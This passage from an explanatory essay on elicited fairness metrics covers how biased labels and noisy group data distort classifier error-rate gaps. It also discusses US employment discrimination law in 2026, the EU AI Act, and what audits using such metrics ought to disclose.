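Biased labels can make a classifier's error rates appear to differ between groups when they are the same. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, 30 of whom will reoffend. In each group, a classifier flags 24 of the 30 and 14 of the other 70, so its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 20%. The police catch every reoffender in group B but only 20 of the 30 in group A. If the classifier flags 8 of the 10 whom the police miss, those 8 appear in the records as false positives. Group A's measured false positive rate is then 22 out of 80, or 27.5%, compared with 20% for group B.

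An auditor would report that the classifier is biased against group A, whose members more often escape arrest. A developer who closed the gap by flagging fewer people in group A would add to that advantage. Even if a person answered every query perfectly, their metric would still rank the resulting classifiers wrongly.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from American healthcare that Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered. Models that chose patients for extra care predicted who would cost the most, on the assumption that cost reflects need. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients. In one model, only 18% of the selected patients were black. A doctor judging how bad it is to miss a patient in need would have been weighting errors about need, but the model's errors were measured against cost.

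Errors in group data usually make gaps look smaller. If a dataset mislabels a random 20% of each of two equal-sized groups as members of the other, every measured gap shrinks to 60% of its true size. X's gaps would appear to be 6 points instead of 10, and Y's 1.2 instead of 2. The λ at which X and Y score equally would rise from 0.33 to 0.45, so a person with a λ of 0.4 would get X even though their preferences favour Y. Jacobs and Wallach recommend that people report their group membership themselves, and warn that inferring race or gender from other data is likely to cause harm even when done carefully.

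In the United States, employers may soon have less of this data. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, has proposed to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workforce, and took comments on the proposal until August 24 (EEOC, 2026). Some state laws may still require employers to collect it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

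Hiranandani and colleagues also assume that groups don't overlap. Suppose a classifier's false negative rate is 30% for black women and white men, and 10% for black men and white women, with equal numbers of truly positive people in each of the four groups. The rate is then 20% for black people and white people overall, and also 20% for women and men overall. The 20-point gaps appear only if the auditor treats the four combinations as separate groups. Doing so means there are fewer people in each group and more queries to answer.

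Some harms have nothing to do with error rates. Jacobs and Wallach note that many American school districts used scores from students' tests to decide whether teachers kept their jobs, often without giving teachers any way to contest the result. Equal error rates across groups of teachers would not have given them a way to appeal.

### How the law limits the choice

American employment law has traditionally compared selection rates, which Ψ leaves out. Under the four-fifths rule, from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The original classifier from the two-group example selects 32% of group B and 50% of group A, a ratio of 64%. If it screened job applicants, it would fail the rule even though Ψ gives it no fairness penalty.

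Ψ can also give the same score to a classifier that passes the rule and one that fails it. Suppose X screens job applicants in two equal groups, each with a base rate of 20%. If the group with the higher false negative rate has the lower false positive rate, X selects 19% of that group and 29% of the other, a ratio of 66%. If the same group has the higher rate of both errors, X selects 27% of it and 21% of the other, a ratio of 78%. At a base rate of 50%, the two ratios would be 80% and 100%, so X would pass in both cases. Ψ gives X the same score in all four cases.

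The rule has never settled liability on its own. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages one group more than others. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A worker might offer Y as the alternative to X, but the employer could reply that Y makes more errors of both kinds. An elicited λ records how someone would resolve that argument, but it doesn't bind a court.

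Federal policy has moved against disparate-impact claims. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that the law should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that selection tests are presumptively job-related. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission then also abandoned such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

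Title VII hasn't changed. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion doesn't have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent its plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, and its agenda projected a final rule in November, effective January 2027. Rescission would remove the agency's rule of thumb but leave Title VII in place. It also wouldn't affect how other agencies use the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

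Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). On this view, an AI screening tool is judged under civil rights law like any other test, by whether it measures what the job requires. That standard concerns validity more than gaps between groups, and eliciting someone's weights doesn't show whether a tool meets it.

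### Separate classifiers for each group

The 2020 queries assume that each group can have its own classifier. If an employer used such classifiers to hire people, two applicants with identical records could get different decisions because of their race or sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Asking someone to compare the classifiers on a screen doesn't raise this problem, but an A/B test on real job applicants would, because it puts the classifiers into use.

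A developer can avoid this by using separate classifiers only in the questions, then applying the elicited metric to models that use the same rule for everyone. The best such model may have larger gaps or more errors than separate classifiers would.

Even this may not satisfy the current federal position. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a neutral practice amounts to intentional discrimination if an employer adopts it to change the racial balance. An employer who picked Y over X because of a high λ would be choosing partly on the basis of racial outcomes. It is unclear whether the argument extends to this choice, because equalizing error rates is different from balancing the numbers hired. Employers can also no longer defend themselves by showing good-faith reliance on the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines, which the agency rescinded in June 2026, as the law firm Venable notes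 in *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

New Haven, Connecticut, had to make a similar choice without any algorithm. Its fire department used an exam to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion, and white candidates did better than the others. Keeping the results would have treated every score alike, but officials discarded them because of the unequal outcome. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination because the city hadn't shown a strong basis in evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

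New Haven's officials chose between the two ideas of fairness after seeing who would gain from each. Eliciting a metric before the exam would have made their priorities clearer and harder to adjust to the results. It wouldn't have made the decision lawful, because the Court's test concerned the evidence of legal risk, not how much weight the city gave to equal outcomes.

The European Union's AI Act gives developers more freedom to choose a metric. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to address them. Providers must also describe in their technical documentation the metrics they used to test for potentially discriminatory impacts. The act doesn't name a fairness metric, set a maximum gap or require anyone to ask the people affected.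 A provider could therefore document an elicited metric, but discrimination law would still apply to the system's decisions. The act also allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions.

### What an audit report should disclose

A reader needs enough information to work out whether someone else's weights, or other data, would change the result. An audit that uses an elicited metric should therefore disclose:

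- **The respondents.** Who answered, in what role, who chose them, and whether they had a stake in the result. If the audited company supplied the answers, the report should say whether it did so before or after building the classifier.
- **The questions.** The exact wording, the rates and charts on the screen, and whether people could say that two options were too close to call.
- **The formula.** Which measures it includes, how it scales the weights, and which ideas of fairness it can't express.
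- **The weights.** The full range that fits the answers, with separate ranges for people who disagree.
- **The checks.** How often people repeated their answers, and how well the metric predicted held-out choices compared with simple baselines.
- **The data.** Where the labels and group memberships came from, how many people of each true class were in each group, and the margin of error on every gap.
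- **The separate rates.** Each group's error rates, selection rate and precision, so that readers can apply their own weights or a legal test.
- **The reversal points.** The values of λ at which the ranking changes, and which rankings hold for every compatible set of weights.

The separate rates matter most, because a reader who rejects the elicited weights can still use them. But they are easy to leave out once a single score is available. According to a review cited in *I think this is fair*, nearly half of the studies that try to reduce unfairness already rely on a single metric.
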